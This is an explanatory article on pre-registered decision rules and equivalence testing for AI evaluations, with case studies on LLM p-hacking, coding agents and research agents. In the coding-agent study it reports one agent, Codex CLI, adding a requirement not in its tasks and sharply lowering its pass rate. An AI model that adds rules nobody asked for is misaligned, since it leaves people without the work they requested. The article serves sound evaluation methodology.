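# Pre-registered decision rules for evaluations: supported, defeated and inconclusive claims

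## What it means to fix a decision rule before an evaluation

An evaluation of an AI system tests whether a claim about the system is true, for example that it refuses to help build a weapon, or that a new version writes better code than the old one. Someone then has to decide what the results show about the claim. A decision rule settles this beforehand by specifying which results will support the claim, which will defeat it and which will leave it open. Pre-registration means fixing the question, the analysis and the rule in a dated record before anyone sees the data. The practice became routine in clinical trials and later spread to psychology, and evaluators of AI systems have begun to adopt it.

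### The basic terms

In an invented example, a firm wants to put a language model on its tax help line. Its claim is that the model "answers more than 75% of customers' questions correctly". The estimand is the exact quantity the claim is about, which here is the share of all future customer questions that this model, at these settings, would answer correctly. Nobody can observe this share directly, so the firm draws 400 questions from its logs and has experts grade the model's answers. They find 328 correct, which gives an estimate of 82%.

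A different set of 400 questions would have given a slightly different figure, so an estimate needs a confidence interval, the range of true values compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. The firm's 95% interval runs from about 78% to 86%. The 95% means that, over many repeated samples, 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true value.

The null hypothesis is the starting assumption that the data must overturn, which for the help line is that the true share is 75% or less. A false positive occurs if the true share is 74% but the firm draws an easy batch of questions and announces success, and a false negative occurs if a hard batch makes the firm miss a true share of 80%. Analysts usually cap the false positive rate at 5%. With 400 questions, the firm then needs at least 315 correct answers to announce success.

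Power is the probability that a test gives a positive verdict, assuming a particular true value. If the model's true share is 80%, a test with 400 questions has a power of about 75%. With 100 questions, the model needs at least 83 correct answers, and the power falls to a little over a quarter, so a firm that ran the smaller test would usually miss a model that was good enough.

A confirmatory analysis tests a claim that the analyst fixed before seeing the data, while an exploratory analysis searches the data for claims worth testing. If the graders notice that the model does badly on inheritance tax, that finding is exploratory. To confirm it, they need new questions, because they got the idea from the old ones.

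### How a result gets over-read

Suppose the model had answered 304 of the 400 questions correctly, or 76%, with an interval from about 72% to 80%. The claim would be inconclusive, but without a fixed rule the analyst could still reach a favourable result in several ways. They could change the metric to give credit for partly correct answers, or drop the inheritance tax questions as too specialised for a help line. They could grade fifty more questions, check the result again, and stop once it meets the threshold. They could also keep the result and soften the claim to "performs strongly on everyday tax questions". An analyst could give a reasonable justification for each of these changes and make all of them in good faith.

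The choice of metric alone can change whether a claim looks supported. The blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* gives the example of predicting how often people will re-post a message on social media. An analyst who predicts only whether a message will reach ten re-posts is right close to 100% of the time, because hardly any message does. An analyst who uses the same data to predict the number of re-posts explains about 35% of the variation. The claim "we can predict what spreads" looks safe after the first analysis but doubtful after the second.

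Selecting among many candidates on one set of data does similar damage. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tried 3,520 rules for ending a model's reasoning early once its provisional answer stops changing. They fixed beforehand what an acceptable rule had to achieve. Their most conservative criterion allowed accuracy to drop by at most one percentage point and required a saving of at least 10% of the tokens, the units of text that a model generates. On the training problems 478 rules passed, which would have looked like success if reported alone, but none passed on the separate problems set aside for selection. They had also committed to reporting such a result as the finding, and they did.

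Readers of AI evaluations can rarely tell how much of this has gone on. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, looked at recent system cards (the documents developers publish alongside a model), including those for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It found very little on why the developers had picked the benchmarks they reported, or whether they had run others and left them out.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

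Registration works in most sciences because the data do not exist when the researcher commits to a rule. But once a company has released a language model, anyone can run the analysis, adjust the prompt until the answer looks right, and only then register the version that worked. Researchers call such adjustment p-hacking, after the p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, proposed that researchers register the full analysis and a list of eligible future models, then run the analysis on the first eligible model released. This prevents anyone outside the developer from tuning a prompt against that model in advance.

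To measure the protection this gives, researchers built two tasks with no effect to find. In one, a model labels 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human-written or AI-written. Those reviews predate public language models, so they assumed the true share of AI text was zero. In the other, a model reads 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picks the day with fewer calories. No one had intervened between the two days, and the later day had fewer calories about half the time. The researchers then acted as someone who badly wants to find an effect. They ran 11 configurations, which differed in prompt wording, worked examples, sampling settings, and whether the model saw items singly or in batches of ten. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written, or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

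They applied the configurations to 14 models released before the registration on 25 March 2026 and 6 released afterwards, all from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Across the 20 models, they counted 23 hacks in the review task. In 17 of these (73.9%), the same configuration failed on the next model. In the diary task, this happened for 32 of 44 hacks (72.7%). The 95% intervals are wide, at 53.5% to 87.5% for the reviews and 58.2% to 83.7% for the diaries.

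The paper's registered test was much smaller. The first eligible model was xAI's Grok 4.20, released six days after the registration. Seven configurations had hacked the model just before it, one in the review task and six in the diary task. Six of the seven (86%) failed on Grok 4.20, but the interval method used for the paper's larger counts would give a range of about 49% to 97%, and all seven cases come from a single pair of models. The paper's description of the registration lists the datasets, the configurations and the thresholds for a hack, but no carry-over rate at which the protocol would have had to be judged a failure.

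The diary figures also need careful reading, because a model that tossed a coin for each of 100 pairs would cross the bar, by picking the later day 53 times or more, in about 31% of runs. The paper sets the bar low on purpose; a conventional test would require 59%. In its results table, 44 of 184 usable diary entries (24%) cross the bar, and 27% of the hacks recurred on the next model, so a hack on one model barely predicted a hack on the next. This tells us less about differences between models than the headline figure suggests. It does show that a researcher who keeps the best of eleven prompts is mostly selecting noise, which a fresh run then exposes. Real biases do recur across models. In the review task, one batched prompt crossed the line on three successive releases, at 3%, 3% and 13%.

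Waiting for a newer model apparently does not give the same protection unless the researcher has committed in advance. On Grok 4.20 itself, 5 of the 22 combinations of task and configuration produced a false effect, so anyone free to search after its release would have found one. Four of the six later models also had at least one such combination. Committing adds little delay, since Thomas and colleagues put the median wait for the next eligible release at about ten days. It also does little to hide real effects. When they planted some in the diary data, the next model detected them again about as often as a second run of the same model did.

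### Evidence from medicine and psychology

The most dramatic-looking figures on whether registration changes what people publish come from heart medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute in the United States. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main measure used to judge the treatment, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on.

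None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance and all of the later ones had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference in results. Kaplan and Irvin checked some of these alternatives and found, for instance, that the share of trials using placebos hardly changed, from 60% to 64%. But their tables also show a shift in what the trials measured. Many of the early successes concerned blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, while most of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which are harder to improve. The later trials alone provide more persuasive evidence, because it doesn't depend on comparing the two periods. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one, so nearly half could have reported a success if the investigators had been free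 to choose their primary outcome at the end.

In psychology, the strictest form of registration is the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found positive results in 44% of published registered reports, against 96% of ordinary papers from the same period. This probably overstates the difference. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) point out that the ordinary papers came from a search for the phrase "test the hypothesis" and did not match the registered reports by topic.

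In parapsychology, a sceptic would expect only about 5% of tests to come out significant, all by chance. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, found that 28.4% of tests were significant in unregistered papers and 8.4% in registered ones. Differences in topic or date did not account for the gap.

Van den Akker and colleagues then made the more careful comparison for ordinary registration, in which no journal reviews the plan. They paired 193 registered studies with 193 unregistered ones on related subjects from the same year, and did not find a lower share of positive results among the registered studies. The registered studies did have larger samples and more often included a power calculation. Larger samples detect more real effects, which may have hidden a fall in false positives, so it remains unclear whether ordinary registration reduces them. Still, the pattern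 across these studies suggests that registration does more to prevent false positives when someone else has checked the plan.

### What different records prove

A registration is only as good as the record that holds it, and evaluators use the word for quite different things.

| Record | What it proves to an outsider | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Private file | Nothing | The author rewrites or backdates it |
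| Hashed file | The file on show matches the hash, a short code computed from its contents | The author made both after seeing the data |
| External timestamp | The contents existed by a certain date | The author stamped ten versions and shows one, or already had the data |
| Third-party registry | The same, with a copy outside the author's control that readers may be able to find | The author already had the data |

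Mo and colleagues report that they kept their protocol in the project's own repository and hashed it before the evaluation, but did not deposit it with a registry. Readers can check that the protocol hasn't changed since it was hashed, but they have to take the researchers' word for the date unless the hash was also sent to someone else at the time.

Registries also make it harder to file many plans and reveal only the one that succeeded. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted, the registry they used, flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after an embargo. But no kind of record rules out that a researcher ran the study before registering it. Jessica says of registration in machine learning that "it's still an honor system". Registering a study before the model is released mostly solves this problem, because anyone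 can compare the registration and release dates. It helps less when the developer's own staff run the study, since they may have had the model for months.

### A protocol for AI evaluations

The fullest template so far is Carro and colleagues' PREP-Eval (Pre-registration and REporting Protocol for AI Evaluations). It divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. The evaluator registers the plan at the end of the planning phase. When the project ends, the evaluator adds a final report to the registration, explaining every departure from the plan. The protocol allows departures and exploration as long as readers can see which parts were added after registration.

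The registration can be public, or the evaluator can show it only to a review board or a trusted third party, an option that matters when the test concerns dangerous capabilities. The paper favours early outside comment because a reviewer may ask for changes to the design, and someone who has secretly finished the study cannot make them. It also describes the protocol as a poor fit for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work, and routine tests whose methods and criteria everyone already accepts.

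On the decision rule itself PREP-Eval is thinner. It asks for success criteria, such as an acceptable width for the confidence interval, and for an analysis plan, but the steps in its main outline do not require a verdict for each possible result. One worked example, a comparison of two face recognition systems, sorts outcomes into significantly better, significantly worse and no difference. To establish "no difference" the evaluator would first need a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as negligible. A complete rule therefore has to state more:

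- the claim, in the words the final report will use;
- the estimand, including the system, its settings, the population of tasks and the measure;
- the tolerance, wherever the claim is that a difference or a failure rate is negligible;
- the amount of data, and when collection stops;
- the analysis, including the confidence level and the treatment of unusable outputs;
- the verdict that follows from each possible result: supported, defeated or inconclusive;
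- the conditions under which the run is invalid and yields no verdict;
- a check that the evaluation can detect a difference known to be there;
- the treatment of several claims tested together, and any weaker fallback claims, each with its own rule.

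## Three possible verdicts: supported, defeated and inconclusive

A firm has updated its language model and wants to tell customers that the update left accuracy on coding problems unchanged. It runs the old and the new version on the same 1,000 items. On about 900 of them the two versions both succeed or both fail, and the other 100 change outcome, some from wrong to right and some from right to wrong. The estimate is the gains minus the losses as a share of all items, so 51 gains and 49 losses make +0.2 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is about 1 point. (For paired items like these it is roughly the square root of the share that changes outcome divided by the number of items, here √(0.10/1,000) = 0.01.)

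No statistical test can support the claim that a true difference is exactly zero, as Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out. The firm therefore registers a tolerance of 2 points, because its customers would not notice a smaller change in either direction. Its claim becomes "the update changed accuracy by less than 2 points", which is an equivalence claim. The verdict depends on where the interval lies:

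- supported, if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2;
- defeated, if the whole interval lies below −2 or above +2;
- inconclusive, if the interval crosses either limit.

The rule uses a 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the estimate. The equivalence test below explains the choice of 90%. An estimate of +0.2 gives an interval of −1.4 to +1.8, which supports the claim. An estimate of −1.0 gives −2.6 to +0.6, so the claim is inconclusive because the true change could be nothing or a drop that customers would notice. An estimate of −2.5 gives −4.1 to −0.9. This interval excludes zero, which is good evidence that the model got worse, but the claim is still inconclusive because the drop could be smaller than 2 points or about twice that. An estimate of −4.0 gives −5.6 to −2.4, which defeats the claim.

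With 1,000 items, the firm's claim is supported only if gains and losses differ by 3 items or fewer. The claim is defeated if they differ by 37 or more, and the result is inconclusive if they differ by 4 to 36.

Suppose instead that the firm had used 10,000 items. The standard error falls to about 0.32 points, and an estimate of −1.0 has an interval from −1.5 to −0.5. The new version is worse than the old one, but the loss is too small to matter, and the firm should probably report both findings.

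### Claims of difference and claims of "no worse than"

The same data can yield different verdicts on different claims. "The update changed accuracy" is true unless the change is exactly zero. An interval that excludes zero supports this claim, but no result can defeat it, because no amount of data can rule out every tiny change. A claim of difference can be defeated only if it names a size or a direction. Any result that supports "The update changed accuracy by at least 2 points" defeats the equivalence claim that accuracy changed by less than 2 points, and vice versa. "The update improved accuracy" is defeated if the whole interval lies below zero.

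Often the firm cares only about losses, so it would claim that the new version is "no more than 2 points worse", which statisticians call a non-inferiority claim. An interval wholly above −2 supports the claim, one wholly below −2 defeats it, and one that crosses −2 leaves it inconclusive. An estimate of +3.0, for example, supports this claim but leaves equivalence inconclusive, because the model may have improved by more than the tolerance.

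| Estimate | Items | 90% interval | "Accuracy changed" | "Changed by less than 2 points" | "No more than 2 points worse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 1,000 | −1.4 to +1.8 | inconclusive | supported | supported |
| −1.0 | 1,000 | −2.6 to +0.6 | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| −2.5 | 1,000 | −4.1 to −0.9 | supported | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| −4.0 | 1,000 | −5.6 to −2.4 | supported | defeated | defeated |
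| +3.0 | 1,000 | +1.4 to +4.6 | supported | inconclusive | supported |
| −1.0 | 10,000 | −1.5 to −0.5 | supported | supported | supported |

The verdicts on "accuracy changed" come from the conventional 95% interval, which also gives a 5% error rate for a claim that could be wrong in either direction.

Lakens sorts results slightly differently. He combines a test of difference with a test of equivalence, so a result can be only equivalent, only different from zero, both, or neither. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) illustrates three of these outcomes by comparing heart rates between two groups, with a tolerance of 3 beats per minute. When the groups are small, neither the difference test (p = 0.28) nor the equivalence test is significant, so the comparison is inconclusive. With many more measurements, the groups are statistically equivalent. In a third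 pair, the difference is statistically significant but negligible.

The fourfold scheme does not distinguish defeated equivalence claims from inconclusive ones. It classifies both the −2.5 and −4.0 estimates as "different and not equivalent", but −2.5 leaves the claim inconclusive and −4.0 defeats it. To separate them, the analyst also has to check whether the whole interval lies beyond the tolerance.

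### The equivalence test

The standard test comes from drug regulation. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) considers how to show that a generic drug delivers the same average amount to the bloodstream as the original. The usual null hypothesis of no difference was unsuitable because a manufacturer could "pass" by failing to detect a difference. Schuirmann, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, started instead from the assumption that the two drugs differ by at least the tolerance, and required the manufacturer's data to reject it.

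That assumption has two halves, one for each direction, and the procedure tests them separately. For the updated model with an estimate of +0.2:

1. Assume that the true change is −2 or lower. The estimate lies 2.2 standard errors above −2, and a one-sided test at 5% requires 1.645, so the analyst rejects the assumption (p = 0.014).
2. Assume that the true change is +2 or higher. The estimate lies 1.8 standard errors below +2, which is again enough (p = 0.036).

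The firm may claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. Lakens recommends reporting the test with the larger p-value, because if that one succeeds, the other must too. With an estimate of −1.0, the upper test succeeds (p = 0.001) but the lower one fails (p = 0.16), because −1.0 is only one standard error from −2.

Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval fits inside the tolerance. The lower end of that interval is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors, so it is above −2 exactly when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above −2. The same reasoning applies to the upper end.

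The firm's risk of a false verdict of equivalence is at most 5%, not 10%, because the true change cannot be both below −2 and above +2. If it is exactly −2, a false verdict requires a false positive on the first test, which happens in at most 5% of runs. Regulators use the same convention. According to Tomek and colleagues, two drug formulations count as bioequivalent when the 90% interval for the ratio of their averages falls between 0.80 and 1.25. For a claim of "no worse than", the analyst drops the second test.

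Lakens gives an example from psychology. An earlier experiment had found that people exposed to organic food judged moral offences much more harshly. The replication compared 89 people who had seen organic food with 95 who had not, and their average judgments were 5.22 and 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had set the tolerance at 0.384 points, based on what the original experiment could have detected. The two tests gave p-values of 0.001 and 0.004, so the researchers could reject any effect that large, which is a much stronger result than finding no significant difference.

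Before Schuirmann's paper, many companies used what he called the power approach. They tested for a difference, and if they found none, they checked that the test would probably have caught a difference as large as the tolerance. This rule can penalize a more precise study. In his example, the tolerance is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. If the standard error is 6, the power approach declares the drugs equivalent. If a better study finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, it doesn't, because the difference is now significant. The two one-sided tests reverse these verdicts, establishing equivalence in the precise study and falling just short in the imprecise one. Under any decision rule for equivalence, a more precise study with the same estimate should never make it harder to show that a difference is small.

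### Failed claims, open claims and broken runs

Schuirmann also cautioned that when the equivalence test fails, the company cannot conclude that the drugs differ by more than the tolerance. It has only failed to show that they don't, and a further study of the same products could still establish equivalence. "Not supported" therefore covers two different situations. At −4.0 the firm has to withdraw its claim about the update, while at −1.0 it can test more items.

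An invalid run produces none of the three verdicts. Suppose the firm discovers that it gave the new version a longer answer limit than the old one, contrary to the registration. The estimate then mixes the effect of the update with the effect of the limit, so there is no verdict, whatever the interval. More items can resolve an inconclusive result, but here they would only make the mixed estimate more precise.

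A breach of a registered plan can weaken the record of a study without changing its results. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, ran four registered studies of harnesses, meaning the prompts, token limits, parsers and other software around a model. In the fourth, they failed to commit one set of hashes before the first replication call. They recorded this deviation after they knew the results, and they now present everything in that study as descriptive. This policy is strict, since nothing suggests that the missing hashes changed any score. But the hashes were meant to let outsiders check the work without having to trust the researchers, and a verdict without them would have required that trust.

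### A study of four coding agents

Many software teams put a file of rules in a code repository and expect AI coding agents to follow it. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested the effect of such a file by giving four agents small programming tasks with no file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length.

Dhuri registered nine hypotheses and read each verdict from a 95% interval. A hypothesis is supported if the interval excludes zero in the predicted direction, and refuted if the interval lies inside a registered band around zero. Any other result is inconclusive, and a hypothesis with fewer than 20 observations gets no verdict. Only one hypothesis was supported, and only in part and for Claude Code, where the rules file and the neutral file cost the same to within 8 cents per task sequence. Three hypotheses were inconclusive, four had too few runs,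 and one went untested because it depended on another.

The rule's general wording allows the same result to both support and refute a claim. If the firm in the running example had predicted a drop, the 10,000-item estimate of −1.0 would exclude zero in the predicted direction and also fall within the tolerance. Dhuri's registration also gives each hypothesis its own refuting condition, which may settle such cases. The rule's 95% interval also makes equivalence harder to establish than a 90% interval would, because it amounts to two one-sided tests at 2.5% each. At an estimate of +0.2, the firm's 95% interval runs from −1.8 to +2.2, so a claim that the 90% interval supports would become inconclusive. Either level is acceptable, but the registration has to state which one it uses.

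The rule's treatment of ties prevented a serious mistake. Dhuri's main hypothesis was that agents write fewer bugs with the rules file than without it. Automatic checkers raised 31 flags, but all were false alarms, so all 56 matched pairs were tied at zero bugs. There were no bugs for the file to prevent, yet the resulting interval, from zero to zero, fits inside any tolerance. Under a rule based only on the interval, the verdict would have been that the file makes no difference. The registration classed such an interval as inconclusive in advance. It also required at least half a bug per repository without the file before the hypothesis could count as refuted.

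The result for another hypothesis differed from zero but was still inconclusive. Dhuri predicted that the file would lower the share of hidden tests passed by no more than five points. The estimate was a drop of 7.7 points, with an interval from −13.4 to −2.6, which excludes zero but includes −5. Nearly all of the drop came from one agent, Codex CLI, which read a line of the file more strictly than the others did and added a requirement that was not in the tasks. The drop was 1.3 points (−3.9 to +0.6) for the other three agents, within the margin, and 31.2 points (−53.2 to −11.3) for Codex CLI alone, far beyond it. Neither breakdown counts as a verdict, since Dhuri labels the first as descriptive and the second rests on 12 pairs. They do suggest that the file was probably harmless for three agents and harmful for one, and that more repositories would not have produced a single answer for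 all four.

The study also nearly produced a verdict from a broken set-up, and only its small sample prevented this. Three of its hypotheses concerned forbidden requests to a mock web service. Dhuri had planned to run the agents with and without a gate that blocks such requests, but an error in the run script put the gate in place for every run, both for agents with the rules file and for agents with no file. The service therefore received no forbidden requests from either group, whatever the agents tried to do. With 15 runs per group, the interval for the difference was −20.4 to +20.4 points, and the sample was below the 20-observation minimum for a verdict. With 35 runs per group, the same zeros would have given an interval of about ±9.9 points, just inside the registered band of ten, and the rule could have returned "refuted". Someone should therefore check the registered conditions for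 a valid run before anyone computes an interval.

### The Discovery Certification Protocol

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for testing whether an AI research agent that reports a good result after dozens of experiments needed those experiments. Fresh copies of the agent receive the same starting information, but not the history of experiments, and try to match the original score. The claim that the experiments were needed passes the protocol's "Core" decision if the original result is a useful improvement, no fresh copy matches it, and there are enough attempts to put a low upper bound on the chance of a match. One qualified match refutes the claim.

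Each attempt gets one of three verdicts under a "no worse than" rule. The tolerance in the two tests on real data was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attempt is a confirmed hit if the interval for its score minus the original's lies wholly above −0.05, a confirmed miss if it lies wholly below, and unresolved otherwise. The claim cannot pass while any attempt is unresolved, so nobody can count an uncertain attempt as a failure to match.

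"Refuted" here means that another route to the result exists, even if it rarely succeeds. If a fresh copy would match the result in 1% of attempts, there is a 62% chance of at least one match in 96 attempts, the number Ning and colleagues used, and one match is enough to refute the claim. The paper keeps the estimated frequency of matches as a separate figure.

The protocol's overall verdicts are pass, refuted, inconclusive and not evaluated. An inconclusive verdict carries a reason, either "audit incomplete" or "statistical uncertainty", and the two tests on real data produced one inconclusive verdict for each reason. Both tests passed Core but were inconclusive on a further decision, "Evidence", which concerns whether truthful feedback from experiments helps the agent. Passing Evidence required the lower end of the interval for the benefit to reach 0.30 and an equivalence check to show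 that two kinds of uninformative feedback differ by less than 0.10.

On a dataset of radar returns, the interval for the benefit was 0.094 to 0.779, which excludes zero but starts well below 0.30. The interval for the equivalence check was −0.095 to +0.129, just past its limit. Both failures are matters of precision, and the reason given was statistical uncertainty. On a dataset about yacht hulls, a protected observation was changed during the equivalence check, so the reason given was an incomplete audit. That is closer to an invalid run than to an inconclusive result, and stating the reason lets a reader tell the two apart. But the yacht claim would have been inconclusive even with a complete audit, because the interval for its benefit was −0.078 to 0.571. A report should probably give every reason that applies.

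### When the analysis changes the verdict

The same data can give different verdicts depending on how the analyst computes the interval. Dhuri also predicted that agents would follow the rules less well as a task went on. The number of new checker flags per 100 lines of code rose by 2.18 between the first step and the third. Dhuri computed the interval with a bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on thousands of random resamples of the data. Resampling individual pairs gives 0.11 to 4.93, which supports the hypothesis. Resampling whole repositories, which accounts for some being harder than others, gives −0.08 to 4.96, which is inconclusive. The registration named the second method, so the verdict is inconclusive.

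*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) reports a headline result that became inconclusive once the analysis accounted for repeated runs. The study planted defects in eight pieces of code and ran several AI review pipelines on each piece three times. A two-pass pipeline found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, against 14 of 24 for a single pass. Treating all the runs as independent gives a p-value of 0.017. But repeated runs on the same code tended to succeed or fail together, and with the eight pieces of code as the unit of analysis, the p-value rises to 0.0625. The two pipelines differed on only five of the eight pieces, and 0.0625 is the smallest two-sided p-value possible with five differences, even when all five favor the same pipeline. Kwon describes the effect as "not observable with this design", which is a good way to describe an inconclusive claim of difference.

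Kwon also compared two versions of the two-pass pipeline, one in which each reviewing model saw the other's list of suspected defects and one in which the list was hidden. The first found the defect in 18 of 24 runs and the second in 22, a difference that was not significant. Kwon declines to write that showing the list makes no difference, because that would be an equivalence claim. A registered rule that said only "if the two versions perform similarly" could not settle this case. One analyst could call them similar because the difference was not significant, and another could call them different because they are 17 points apart. Neither could be shown wrong unless the rule stated how large a difference still counts as similar.

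Wording matters for the same reason. Xu and Chen write that a simple setting was "not meaningfully worse" than a more elaborate harness when the data support a non-inferiority claim, and "not detectably above" when they only fail to find a difference. In one test, two harnesses reached 54.0% and 54.5% accuracy, while giving the same answer to every question would have scored 53.9%. "Not detectably above" is the right description of this result, which doesn't prove that the harnesses are no better than a constant answer. Summaries can lose information even when the wording is careful. The abstract reports that the simple setting was not meaningfully worse in 7 of 9 comparisons, but readers can't tell from this count alone whether the other two claims were defeated or inconclusive.

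### Other three-way rules

Some statisticians prefer rules that do not use one-sided tests. Lakens mentions two Bayesian alternatives, a region of practical equivalence and Bayes factors. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a distribution that describes the analyst's beliefs about the true value, and update it with the data.

The region of practical equivalence, which the psychologist John Kruschke popularised, is the same as a tolerance. After seeing the data, the analyst computes the 95% most credible values, then accepts equivalence if they all lie inside the region, rejects it if they all lie outside, and otherwise makes no decision. With a flat prior, these values match the ordinary 95% interval in the running example. The rule is therefore stricter than the equivalence test, and an estimate of +0.2 is inconclusive even though the probability that the true change lies within the tolerance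 is about 95%.

A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. *baymedr*, an R package and web application, calculates Bayes factors for superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority designs. For the updated model, the two hypotheses could be "changed by less than 2 points" and "changed by 2 points or more". The table below uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. A factor above 3 supports equivalence and one below 1/3 defeats it.

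The second-generation p-value is the share of the 95% interval that lies inside the tolerance, with an adjustment for very wide intervals. A value of 1 supports equivalence, 0 defeats it, and anything in between is inconclusive.

| Estimate | Items | Equivalence test | Region of practical equivalence | Bayes factor | Second-generation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 1,000 | supported | inconclusive | supported (16) | inconclusive (0.96) |
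| −1.0 | 1,000 | inconclusive | inconclusive | supported (4.7) | inconclusive (0.76) |
| −2.5 | 1,000 | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive (0.46) | inconclusive (0.37) |
| −4.0 | 1,000 | defeated | defeated | defeated (0.05) | defeated (0) |
| −1.0 | 10,000 | supported | supported | supported (about 900) | supported (1) |

The rules give the same verdict in clear cases and differ near the limits. The Bayes factor is the most lenient here because its threshold of 3 is low. With this prior, a factor of 3 means a probability of about 87% that the true change lies within the tolerance, whereas a result that only just passes the equivalence test means about 94% under a flat prior. With a threshold of 10, the estimate of −1.0 from 1,000 items becomes inconclusive, and the Bayes factor gives the same verdict as the equivalence test in every row. Reducing the prior's standard deviation from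 2 points to 1 also lowers the factor for that estimate from 4.7 to 2.7, which is inconclusive even at a threshold of 3. A more common kind of Bayes factor tests whether the change is exactly zero. It has no tolerance, so with 10,000 items and an estimate of −1.0 it would favour a difference, even one too small to matter.

Tomek and colleagues note that analysts can read the p-values of an equivalence test as graded evidence instead of sorting results into categories, and that a fixed cut-off may be inappropriate in exploratory work. They still consider cut-offs useful where formal error control is required, including in registered studies. Lakens suggests that researchers report Bayesian and conventional tests side by side, which is fine as long as the registration names the test that determines the verdict. Otherwise, a firm with an estimate of −1.0 could look at all four columns and then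 claim that the Bayes factor showed its update to be harmless.

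## Why an inconclusive result is not evidence of equivalence

Suppose the firm with the updated model had tested only 250 items. Ten answers changed from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong, so the estimated drop in accuracy is 2 points, equal to the tolerance. The standard error is also 2 points, and a conventional test for a difference gives p = 0.32. An engineer reports "no significant difference between the versions", and the marketing department rewrites this as "the update left accuracy unchanged".

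### The missing premise

Written out in full, the marketing department's argument is:

1. The test found no significant difference.
2. If the update had changed accuracy by 2 points or more, the test would have found a significant difference.
3. Therefore, the update changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first premise only reports the result. The second, that the test would have detected a change as large as the tolerance, depends on the test's power, and people who argue this way seldom state or check it. With 250 items, an estimated change has to reach about 3.9 points (1.96 standard errors) to count as significant. If the true drop is 2 points, only about 17% of runs will give a significant result, so the second premise is false.

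A high p-value doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same. It means that the data would not be very surprising if nothing had changed, but they may be just as unsurprising if accuracy fell by 2 points. In this example, they fit a 2-point drop better than no change. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a guide for biologists, explains that a conventional p-value can count against the null hypothesis but never in its favour.

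### How often each rule goes wrong

The table assumes that the update lowered true accuracy by exactly 2 points, so the claim that it changed accuracy by less than 2 points is false. It compares two ways of reaching a favourable verdict: reading a non-significant difference as "no change" and passing the equivalence test from the previous section.

| Items | Standard error | No significant difference | Equivalence test passes |
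|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.0 points | 83% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point | 48% | 4% |
| 4,000 | 0.5 points | 2% | 5% |

The equivalence test wrongly passes in at most 5% of runs at any sample size. With 250 items it practically never passes, because a 90% interval about 6.6 points wide cannot fit inside a tolerance band 4 points wide.

The faulty reading therefore gives firms a reason to run small studies. A firm that wants to announce "no change" has an 83% chance of doing so with 250 items, even though the model has become noticeably worse. With 50 items, it could hardly fail, because only about five items would change outcome. As in Kwon's study of code review, five are too few for a significant result even if they all change in the same direction. Under the equivalence test, the firm has a reason to run a larger study, because a small sample cannot support its claim.

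With a lot of data, the faulty reading becomes too strict instead, because even a negligible loss, such as the earlier estimate of −1.0 from 10,000 items, is statistically significant.

Above about 3,250 items, every non-significant result also passes the equivalence test. At that number, the test for a difference has 95% power to detect a 2-point drop, so the firm can make the second premise true by planning for that much power at the tolerance. But researchers usually plan for 80%, which is not enough. With 2,000 items, the firm would have about 81% power. Estimates of −0.5 and −1.3 would then both be non-significant, but only the first would pass the equivalence test. The second (p = 0.07) would have a 90% interval from −2.5 to −0.1, which extends past the 2-point tolerance, so the claim would be inconclusive.

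### "Negative" trials in medicine

Medical statisticians have documented this mistake since the 1970s. In *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size* (1978), Freiman, Chalmers and colleagues re-examined 71 trials that had been published as "negative" because they found no significant benefit. The risk of missing a true 25% improvement was greater than 10% in 67 of the trials, and the risk of missing a true 50% improvement was that high in 50. The 90% confidence intervals were consistent with a 25% improvement in 57 trials and a 50% improvement in 34. The researchers concluded that many of the treatments labelled "no different from control" had not received a fair test.

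In *Statistical Power, Sample Size, and Their Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Moher, Dulberg and Wells (1994) reviewed 383 trials published in three leading journals between 1975 and 1990. They classed 102 as negative and could calculate power for 70 of them. Only 16% of those 70 had at least 80% power to detect a 25% difference between the treatments, and only 36% had that much power to detect a 50% difference. Only 20 of the 102 reports commented on whether the observed difference was clinically important.

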